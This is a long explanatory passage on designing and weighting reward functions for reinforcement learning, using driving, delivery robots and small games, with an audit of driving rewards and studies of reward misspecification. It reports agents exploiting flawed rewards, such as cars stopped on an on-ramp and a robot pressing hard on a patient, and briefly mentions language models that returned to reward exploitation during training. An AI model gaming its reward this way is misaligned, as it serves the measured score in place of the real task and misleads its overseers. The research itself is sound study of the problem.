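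Willingness to pay is a better measure here if the designer prices where the passenger gets out instead of the distance covered. Suppose a completed trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a cancelled trip is worth nothing, and being left halfway is worth −$5. The service that cancels half its trips then averages $10 a trip, and the one that leaves every passenger halfway averages −$5. These values are hard to know, however. As Knox and colleagues point out, a passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

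Passenger experience is even vaguer. A car that brakes late may frighten its passengers even if they were never in danger, and a score based on collisions would miss this. Surveys could measure it, but self-reports are biased, and a survey after every ride could annoy people. Knox and colleagues suggest it might be better to observe whether passengers use the service again.

Terms can also overlap. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. Suppose a crash does $5,000 of damage to the car and $20,000 of harm to others. If the collision term covers all of this and the repair term adds another $5,000, the score counts a $25,000 loss as $30,000. Deleting the repair term would ignore wear from rough driving, and deleting the collision term would ignore harm to other people. Knox and colleagues solve this by splitting the collision term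 into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, and then keeping repairs in only one term.

Analysts of public projects must watch for the same error. The US Department of Transportation tells applicants that, for a new pedestrian crossing, they should not claim both the value of fewer accidents and the value pedestrians put on feeling safer. It also leaves drivers' wages out of the operating costs of trucks, because the value of travel time already includes them. Applicants also cannot add a rise in property values to the benefits that caused it.

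### When willingness to pay depends on wealth

Suppose a driverless taxi has to choose which of two people to pick up first, and the other will wait ten minutes longer. One would pay $20 to avoid the wait, and the other, who earns a tenth as much, would pay $2. If the score adds up willingness to pay, the taxi will pick up the richer person first every time, even if both dislike waiting equally. If risks of death are valued the same way, the penalty for driving dangerously is smaller in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one.

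A designer can avoid this by using one average price for everybody, so that ten minutes of waiting counts the same whoever waits. US agencies largely do this. They raise the value of a statistical life as average incomes rise, but they don't give richer groups a higher value than poorer ones. The federal value of time spent on local personal travel is also the same for all travellers.

A single price can work against poorer people when they pay for the benefit themselves. At $21.80 an hour, saving fifteen minutes is worth $5.45. A taxi company that used this figure would count a ride as improved if it took fifteen minutes less and cost $5 more, even though a passenger who would rather have kept the $5 is worse off.

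Another option is to weight each dollar by how much it is worth to the person who gains or loses it. A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The $20 and the $2 in the taxi example then count equally. But the designer has to know people's incomes and decide how quickly the value of money falls as income rises, which means deciding how much one person's dollar counts relative to another's.

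Some economists defend the unadjusted sum. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, they argue, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and governments can deal with inequality through taxes and benefits. This is a reasonable division of labour when such compensation takes place. The taxi's reward does nothing to bring it about, however, and the person who waits may never receive any. (A more basic objection is that some goods have no price at all, which a later section discusses.)

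### A weight depends on its range

Many designers don't use prices. They rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 and then give it a weight. Decision analysis, which studies how to make choices with several goals, has long dealt with scores of this kind, and its classic text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The usual form is

score = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …

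where each x is an attribute, such as delivery time, and each v converts it to a scale from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. A weight is then the value of moving that attribute from its worst level to its best. It says nothing about how important the attribute is in general.

The delivery robot's times range from 30 minutes to 10, and its energy use from 900 Wh to 350. At 50 Wh per minute, the 20-minute improvement in time is worth 1,000 Wh, while the improvement in energy is 550 Wh. Dividing each by the total of 1,550 Wh gives weights of about 0.65 for time and 0.35 for energy.

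Suppose that roadworks close the slow route. The remaining times range from 10 to 15 minutes, a difference worth 250 Wh, and the energy use ranges from 500 to 900 Wh, a difference of 400 Wh. The correct weights become 0.38 for time and 0.62 for energy, although a minute is still worth 50 Wh. If the designer rescales the measures to these ranges but keeps the old weights, the fast route scores 0.65 and the steady route 0.35. The implied value of a minute rises to about 145 Wh, and the robot wrongly switches to the fast route.

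Swing weighting is a way to choose weights that accounts for the range of each measure. The designer imagines a delivery that is worst on both measures, at 30 minutes and 900 Wh, and decides which single improvement would be most valuable. If that is cutting the time to 10 minutes, that swing gets 100 points. The designer then rates the other swing, from 900 Wh to 350 Wh, relative to the first. A rating of 55 gives weights of 100/155 for time and 55/155 for energy, the same 0.65 and 0.35 as before. Saving a minute is then worth 5 points and saving a watt-hour 0.1 points, so a minute is worth 50 Wh.

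The same exercise can help with safety. If the available routes differ in their risk of death by only 1 in 100 million, the swing in safety is worth 14 cents at the department's 2024 price, while five minutes of one passenger's time is worth $1.82. Saving five minutes would then outweigh the added risk, even though almost anyone will say that safety matters more than speed.

Prices in dollars are also valid only within a range. The US Department of Transportation's value for each extra foot of pavement applies only to pavements up to 30 feet wide, because the studies behind it covered little beyond that. The first six feet are probably worth more to pedestrians than an extension from 30 feet to 36. If the price per foot were constant, a learner that kept widening pavements would earn the same reward for each foot even when the extra width brought little benefit.

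### When a designer may add at all

Swing weighting produces weights for any list of attributes, including those that a designer shouldn't add together. For choices without risk, the main condition for adding attributes is preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between some attributes must not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the robot delivers hot food. A customer might accept an extra 200 Wh to save a minute while the food is hot, but only 20 Wh once it has gone cold. The trade-off between time and energy then depends on temperature, and no sum of separate scores for the three can represent that.

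If there are three or more attributes and every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive score exists, given some technical conditions. The score for each attribute may still be nonlinear, as with pavement width. A weighted sum of the raw measures also needs constant exchange rates, so that the thirtieth minute of delay is as bad as the first.

Reinforcement learning maximises an expected score, so the score also has to rank gambles correctly. This takes a stronger condition, additive independence: only the odds for each attribute on its own may matter, not how the attributes occur together. Consider two coin tosses for a driverless taxi:

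- In the first, the car either arrives without a collision or has a collision and doesn't arrive.
- In the second, the car either arrives after a collision or doesn't arrive and has no collision.

Both tosses give an even chance of arriving and an even chance of a collision, so every additive score rates them equally. But someone who only wants to arrive without a collision will choose the first, because the second never achieves that. Knox and colleagues mention this aim as a case where a linear reward could be wrong.

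Keeney and Raiffa describe a more flexible score for two attributes, which includes a product:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ scores arrival and u₂ scores the absence of a collision, each from 0 to 1. The formula applies if the ranking of gambles on either attribute doesn't depend on the level at which the other is fixed. When k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the product term drops out and the score is additive. When both are close to 0, the product term dominates, and the taxi scores well only if it both arrives and avoids a collision.

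## How do designers set weights in practice, and do the results pass simple tests?

Prices and swing weighting let a designer choose weights before training, but most designers start with plausible numbers, see what the learner does, and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

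### Tuning by trial and error

For a self-driving car, the designer might start with +1 point per metre of progress and −10 points for a collision. They train a policy with this reward and watch it drive. If the car clips other vehicles, they raise the collision penalty. If it fails to enter a junction, they lower the penalty or raise the reward for progress. They then retrain the policy, and repeat this until they are satisfied with the driving.

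A reward function can have many coefficients to tune. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists at least 20, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and 1/90 for pointing in the wrong direction. Five possible values for each of 20 coefficients would give about 95 trillion combinations, so a designer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

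Good behaviour also doesn't show that the weights are right. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot would really give up 50 Wh to save a minute, but starts with a rate of 5 Wh per minute. The robot takes the slow route. The designer raises the rate to 20, and the robot switches to the steady route. This is the route the designer wanted, so they stop tuning, though any rate between 10 and 80 would have given the same result. Later, a new road opens that takes 12 minutes and 590 Wh. At 50 Wh per minute, the new road totals 1,190 Wh and the steady route 1,250, so the new road is better. At the tuned rate of 20, the totals are 830 and 800, so the robot stays on the steady route.

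Knox and colleagues raise this problem in their study of driving rewards, and add that a designer may tune the reward to suit one learning algorithm. Using the same reward to compare several algorithms then gives that one an unfair advantage. Designers also tend to train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final policy may behave differently from the ones they watched while tuning it.

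Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune extra rewards used only to guide learning, if these are separate from the true reward. The designer may also change the true reward if they watch the learner and change their mind about what they want.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the reviewers asked the papers' authors for the missing details. The eight author teams that explained how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the learner drove well enough.

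Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision appears to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

In some cases the crash penalty was too small. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, the car gained one point per metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashed halfway scored about 501 points, while one that stayed parked scored 0. In another paper, the car lost 10 points for a collision, about what it gained in 0.2 seconds of driving at 5 metres per second.

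A reward can also fail by penalizing standing still too heavily. In one of the seven, the car lost points for every second below its target speed, so staying parked until time ran out scored about −3,711, while the halfway crash scored 175.

These scores are estimates. When a paper didn't give a trip length, Knox and colleagues assumed 1 km. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They expect other assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result. One of the seven papers was about a racing game, where a crash matters much less.

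### How much risk makes driving worthwhile?

Ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a low bar, because real driving always carries some risk. A stricter test is to find the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. This is an indifference point, like the odds at which a gamble is exactly as good as a certain draw in chess. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the two options tie when

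score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose a 10 km trip pays 100 points for progress, parking pays 0, and a crash always comes halfway. With a crash penalty of 250, a trip that ends in a crash scores 50 − 250 = −200. The equation becomes

0 = 100p − 200(1 − p), so p = 2/3

Two successful trips therefore make up for one crash. These three trips cover 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 km, so a car that crashes less often than once every 25 km scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

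The calculation is simpler when parking gives zero reward. Progress earns 10 points per km here, so driving and parking score the same when the points earned between crashes equal the crash penalty.

| Crash penalty | Distance per crash at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 km |
| 250 | 25 km |
| 20,000 | 2,000 km |
| 10 million | 1 million km |

With a penalty of 50, a car that crashes on every trip scores as well as a parked one. To rule out driving that causes more than one crash per million km, the penalty has to be 10 million. Few designers would reach that number if they started at 10 and kept doubling the penalty until the driving looked reasonable. They could instead base the penalty on the harm a crash does by measuring reward in money, as Knox and colleagues also propose.

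The two reward functions that had ranked the crash below parking did badly on this test. One, for crossing an intersection, gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. With the time penalty included, parking until time ran out scored −1, a success 0.8 and a crash −10.1. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected score when about one attempt in six ends in a crash, or one crash every 0.11 km.

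The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. A successful trip scored about −31, parking −120 and a crash about −2,342. The appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, which omits most of the speed penalty, but the final result fits the larger figure. Driving and parking score equally at a rate of one crash per 1.02 km. Because the reward penalizes waiting heavily, a successful trip scores 89 points more than parking, and 25 successful trips make up for one crash.

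For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. They multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of these teenagers. Even with the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would score better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they do. The estimate for the teenagers is rough, but a tenfold error would not change the result.

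### The case for small crash penalties

One defence of these rewards is that a beginner has to be allowed to crash. Suppose a car earns 10 points per km and, at the start of training, crashes once per km. Any crash penalty above 10 points then makes parking the better choice. With a penalty of 10 million, the car could learn to stay parked, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, and never get the practice it needs to improve.

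Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty that suits a beginner soon becomes too small. When the car crashes only once per 1,000 km, a penalty of 10 hardly affects its choices, even if a little more caution would make it safer. The designer would have to raise the penalty as the driving improved. But the harm from a crash doesn't depend on how well the car usually drives, so the true reward should stay the same.

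They suggest two ways to avoid the problem. The designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Or the designer can decide on the true penalty first, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it in stages to the true value.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and they list it as work for others. A very large penalty may also cause the numerical problems described earlier.

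### Driving rewards since the audit

Small crash penalties are still in use. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes off 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The episode continues after a crash, so a car that collides once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying where it was. If a crash stopped the car from arriving, driving would score the same on average as staying put when the car had three successes for every four crashes. The low penalty puts nobody in danger because these agents drive only in simulation, but the same weights would be unsuitable for a real car.

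Some researchers train a policy on many sets of weights instead of one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws most of the weights at random and gives them to the policy as inputs, so the simulator contains both careful and reckless drivers. The weight on hitting another vehicle ranges from 0 to 1, and the penalty grows with speed. At 10 metres per second, the penalty can reach 2 points, as much as the agent earns for passing eight waypoints. When the weight is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive, so the agent loses all its later rewards. Anyone using the policy in a real car would still have to choose which reward weights to give it.

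*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates part of its reward by multiplying progress by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, each between 0.1 and 1. Bad driving therefore shrinks the reward for progress but can't make it negative. A crash, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, replaces the score for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5. The indifference-point test would not settle how cautious this car is, because the training method also applies penalties outside the reward.

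### What experts do with four numbers

Driving rewards are complicated and nobody knows the true one, so Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a small game called Hungry Thirsty, where the true reward is simple. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

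The designer chooses only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One correct choice is a reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available learning algorithm could learn from this reward.

The 30 participants had experience or training in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. They came from four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train agents during that time. They received $40, with another $10 for the ten best results. On average they tried about four different rewards.

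Sixteen of the 30 designers (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these mistakes appeared only when the food and water were far apart. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, so a designer who tested only with this arrangement could easily have missed the error.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to participants' habit of rating how good each situation is. In comments during the task, 83% of participants mentioned doing this. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers seem to rank the situations reasonably by how pleasant they are, but the learner adds up rewards over time, so an agent that stays at the water can collect 0.3 again and again. In the hardest layout of the smaller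 grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way and then losing a point per step, so its best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

The participant's reward included everything that mattered but weighted thirst and hunger incorrectly relative to each other. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the time spent in each situation matters.

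### Tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards to one algorithm. For each of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, they trained three standard algorithms on every reward the person had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes and submitted one that gave 1,031 with the same algorithm.

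The 68% figure depends on a fairly generous definition. An earlier reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 steps without hunger over the 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 of the 200 steps in each. Doing so with one of the three algorithms was enough, even though that might not be the one the participant had used.

Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger experiment without participants. They trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 5,196 rewards for the same game, ten times each. They ranked the rewards by the true score collected during training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates) and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. Changing the algorithm made a similar difference. For 107 rewards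 written by the participants, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Part of this is expected, because the discount factor is itself an exchange rate. The scores also cover all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learned as well as how well it performed at the end. With two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain true score. Booth and colleagues studied only one small game, but a designer who copies weights from a paper and then uses a different algorithm can't assume the weights will still work.

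Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and another that helps the learner. They also see their results as support for inverse reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations they had in mind. If the delivery robot's designer is happy with the steady route at a rate of 20, we can infer only that the true rate is probably between 10 and 80. When the new road opens, a program that accounts for this range can act cautiously or ask for guidance instead of treating 20 as exact.

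Looking for situations where a reward fails also helps. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that proposes new test environments to the designer. In experiments with a simulated designer, the proposed environments led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or because they looked hardest. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

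### Checking a reward against someone's preferences

Training a policy is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. A designer can instead ask someone who knows the task to rank a few outcomes, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the full course of one episode, such as a single drive. The formula is

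coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (complete agreement).

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above parking, though a person would probably rank it below. If so, the reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs that can be formed from four options (a certain success, this policy, parking and a certain crash). Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

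The score depends on which options are in the list. Without the risky policy, the same reward would score a perfect 1, because it ranks success above parking and parking above a crash. The coefficient therefore works best when the list includes the kind of gamble used in the indifference-point test. It also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the mistake is trivial or deadly.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. They also found the choice less demanding with the added information. However, the study's "expert" ranking came from the true score, which a designer would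 not normally have.

In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone saw pairs of video clips, the clip an expert chose from each pair, and the score their current weights gave each clip. Six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed between the flags in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's weights.

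The difference is large, but the groups are very small. The average and the standard error for the group of five are both 0.20, as they would be if one person's weights worked every time and the other four people's never did. The coefficient didn't save much effort. People with it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it.

The same paper also describes a program that tunes the reward automatically. It uses Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of the coefficient, to make the reward agree with as many of a person's choices as possible. On three standard tasks, these rewards did as well as or better than rewards learned with the usual method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles.

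### Language models that write rewards

Designers can also automate the trial and error with a language model. Eureka, a 2023 system, made this approach well known. The language model reads a description of the task, and usually the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy does best. It then gives the model a record of how each term changed during training, and the model writes a new set.

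*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round from a real run in which a robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it.

Later systems change parts of this loop. REvolve (2025) improves several groups of rewards side by side. RDA (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to assess pictures of the robot at work, instead of measuring a success rate. The 2026 paper re-implemented 14 methods and compared six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks and RDA on the fourth, with few clear differences between the rest. Of the 30 design choices that the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped, including summarising the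 feedback for the language model.

The paper also found that extra rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and in later rounds the language models mainly adjust the coefficients. In that respect, the models work much like the human designers in the driving audit, but faster.

Rewards written by language models often beat hand-written ones on benchmark scores. But most of these systems use the benchmark score to decide which reward to keep, so they need a good measure of success beforehand. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers in one study watched recordings and rated how well each policy had completed its task. Their ratings matched the scores fairly closely on simple robot-arm tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 on tasks in which a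 robot assists a patient and 0.26 on tasks for humanoid robots.

One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine reached at least 75% of the top benchmark score, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand that reached similar scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The benchmark's score was therefore at least partly at fault, and a better search for weights would not have fixed that.

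## What happens when the weights are wrong?

A wrong weight does harm only if it changes what the learner does. The harm then depends on the size of the error and on how much the new behaviour differs from the best one. A few lines of algebra give an upper limit on this harm.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose the true reward and the proxy are weighted sums of the same measures and differ only in their weights. For each measure, let w be the true weight, v the weight the designer set, and M the expected total over an episode. Policy A is the best policy under the true weights, and policy B is the one the learner chose. The loss in true reward from using B is

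loss = Σ w × (M_A − M_B)

where Σ means adding up over all the measures. The learner chose B because B scores at least as well as A on the proxy, so

Σ v × (M_A − M_B) ≤ 0

Subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't make the loss smaller. Therefore

loss ≤ Σ (w − v) × (M_A − M_B)

Replacing each term on the right-hand side with its absolute value cannot lower the sum. The loss is therefore at most the sum, over all measures, of the size of the weight error times the size of the difference in that measure between the best policy and the chosen one.

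The delivery robot's cost is its energy use plus r for every minute, so r is the only weight that can be wrong. Suppose the true value of r is 50 Wh per minute.

| Rate set | Error | Route learned | Loss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | slow | 600 Wh | 41 × 15 = 615 Wh |
| 11 | 39 | steady | 0 | 0 |
| 79 | 29 | steady | 0 | 0 |
| 81 | 31 | fast | 150 Wh | 31 × 5 = 155 Wh |

With a rate of 9, the robot takes the slow route, whose true total is 1,850 Wh, compared with 1,250 Wh for the steady route. The limit on the loss is 15 Wh higher than the actual loss because the slow route scores 15 Wh better on the proxy. The loss here jumps from zero to 600 Wh as the error in the rate grows from 39 to 41. The error of 31 in the other direction causes a smaller loss, mainly because the fast route saves only five minutes.

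A designer can use the limit before training, without knowing which route the robot will learn. Delivery times differ by at most 20 minutes, so an error of 41 Wh per minute in the weight can't lower the true score by more than 820 Wh. Accuracy therefore matters most when the learner can change the measure a lot or when the true weight is very large. If the correct penalty for a crash is 10 million points and the designer sets it to 10, one extra crash in every 1,000 trips can lower the true score by about 10,000 points a trip.

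Only the ratios between weights matter, so the two sets of weights must be on the same scale to be compared. This is why the energy weight here is 1 in both. The limit also assumes that the learner reaches the best possible proxy score. If it doesn't, the shortfall must be added to the limit. For example, at a rate of 11, a robot that settles on the slow route by mistake is 15 Wh short on the proxy and loses 39 × 15 + 15 = 600 Wh.

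*Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends an older bound of this kind to cases where both the weights and the environment change, such as when a robot that learned its routes in one town has to deliver in another.

### When ending the episode early pays

Suppose an agent searches for a prize worth 10 points. Searching costs 0.1 points a second and takes 20 seconds, whether or not the agent finds the prize. Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point and ends the episode. With p as the chance of getting the prize, searching scores on average

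10p − 0.1 × 20 = 10p − 2

Hitting the obstacle immediately scores −1. Searching averages −1.5 for an agent with a 5% chance of the prize, −1 at 10% and −0.5 at 15%, so the agent does better to hit the obstacle if its chance is below 10% and to search if it is above.

The designer probably meant the −1 as a deterrent, but the agent loses 2 points in a full search. If the obstacle penalty were more than 2 points, searching would be better even for an agent that never found anything. Reducing the time penalty to less than 0.05 points a second would also work, though the agent would then have less reason to hurry.

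Another way to change the cost of time is to add a constant to the reward at every step. This can look harmless, because adding 10 degrees to every temperature doesn't change which day was warmest. It is harmless if all episodes have the same length, since every policy then gains the same total. It isn't harmless here:

- Adding 0.1 a second makes time free. Searching scores 10p, which always beats −1.
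- Subtracting a further 0.1 a second makes the score for searching 10p − 4. The agent now needs a chance above 30%, so the one with 15% also hits the obstacle.
- Adding 1 a second makes each second of searching worth 0.9 points. If taking the prize ended the episode, an agent standing next to it would get 10 points for taking it and 18 for wandering about until time ran out.

The constant acts as a weight on the length of the episode, a measure the designer may not have listed, so the limit on the loss applies to it too. For the agent with a 15% chance, subtracting a further 0.1 a second is a weight error of 0.1. Episode length differs by 20 seconds, so the loss can't be more than 2 points. The actual loss is 0.5, from −0.5 to −1.

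The designer can make the constant harmless by continuing to add it for the time left after an early finish. The team that trained the stair-climbing robot did something similar by adding 9 points to the goal reward for every remaining step. In a task that never ends, a constant c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

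### A bad reward or a poor learner?

The agent's chance of getting the prize depends on its skill. A beginner with a 5% chance may learn to hit the obstacle instead of searching, and so never become skilled enough for searching to earn more reward. This can happen even with weights that would work well for a skilled agent.

Something like this may have happened in a game that went viral on the Chinese web. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese news article, gives the rewards as +10 for a wolf that catches a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for each second. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf had learned to run into the rock. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when trained for longer. This account is second-hand, and we can't tell whether the rock was ever the wolf's best option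 without knowing how often it caught a sheep at each stage.

In a small experiment by Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, an agent on a grid of 25 squares received +10 for reaching the goal, which took eight steps, and −10 for falling into a pit, which took four. Any other step gave −0.1, and the discount factor was 0.95. Jueng then changed the reward for the pit to +5, and the agent learned to go into a pit in all ten training runs.

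With this reward, the best policy is still to go to the goal, which is worth 6.38 points from the start, while going into the pit is worth only about 4.0. The agent kept finding the nearer pit, which ended the episode before it could discover anything better. This looks like a learner exploiting a bad reward, and Jueng at first read it that way. The pit becomes the best option only when its reward is above 7.774. With a reward of +20, the agent again went into a pit in all ten runs, and this time that was the best policy.

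The two failures look the same to an observer but need different repairs. With +20, the designer has to change the reward. With +5, more exploration might be enough, although the correct value would still be −10. If the original rewards are the true ones, the agent trained with +5 loses 15.24 points, 12.86 because the weight is wrong and 2.38 because the agent didn't learn the best policy for that weight. In larger tasks nobody can compute the best policy for this comparison, so it is often unclear whether the reward or the learning is at fault.

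Language models can also return to exploiting a reward when they are too rarely rewarded for solving problems properly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that did this after spending part of their training solving problems properly. The researchers capped the number of correct answers that could count towards each training update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made both models return to exploiting the reward sooner. With easier problems, one of the models never returned to exploiting it.

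### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested on purpose what wrong rewards do. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies and scored them on a true reward that the agents never received. The experiments used four simulated environments:

- Traffic: the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. One road has cars joining from an on-ramp, and another narrows from four lanes to one.
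- COVID: each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social restrictions, using test results from a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- Riverraid: the agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.
- Glucose: every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies into misweightings, wrong measures and proxies with too narrow a scope. A wrong measure (their term is "ontological") replaces what the designer cares about with something else, such as rewarding high average speed when the designer wants short journeys. A proxy with too narrow a scope measures the right thing in only some places or at some times, such as speeds on the highway but not on local streets.

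The agents were trained as neural networks of different sizes so that their ability would vary. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Type | True reward fell as networks grew? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty on acceleration | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty on lane changes | misweighting | yes | yes |
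| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | wrong measure | yes | yes |
| Traffic | monitors speed only near the merge | narrow scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | too small a weight on health | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | wrong measure | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too small a weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | wrong measure | no | no |
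| Glucose | health risk replaces cost | wrong measure | yes | no |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, but in only one of the four misweightings. (The COVID proxy that ignores political cost could equally count as a missing item.)

The limit on the loss suggests why using the wrong measure would do more damage than using the wrong weight. Suppose the true reward includes commute time and the proxy includes average speed instead. The proxy then gives commute time no weight, so the limit is at least as large as the whole harm from longer commutes. A misweighted proxy keeps part of the true weight on commute time, so it still penalises longer commutes.

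However, nine cases are too few to show this pattern reliably. If the five harmful proxies had been spread over the nine at random, there would be a one in six chance that at most one of the four misweightings was harmful. The result also depends on how wrong the researchers made each weight. The crash penalties in the audited driving rewards were too small by factors of thousands or more, and those rewards would probably have done worse.

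A "no" in the table means only that true reward didn't fall as networks grew, so some agents may still have behaved badly. For a separate test, one of the researchers compared the true rewards of traffic policies and labelled each policy acceptable or problematic. In the two misweighted traffic tasks, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic.

### Sudden shifts

In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. On the highway with the on-ramp, agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

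In the COVID simulation, larger networks brought in strict rules earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy did very well on the proxy reward but not on the true reward, because strict rules can cause public anger when infections aren't visible.

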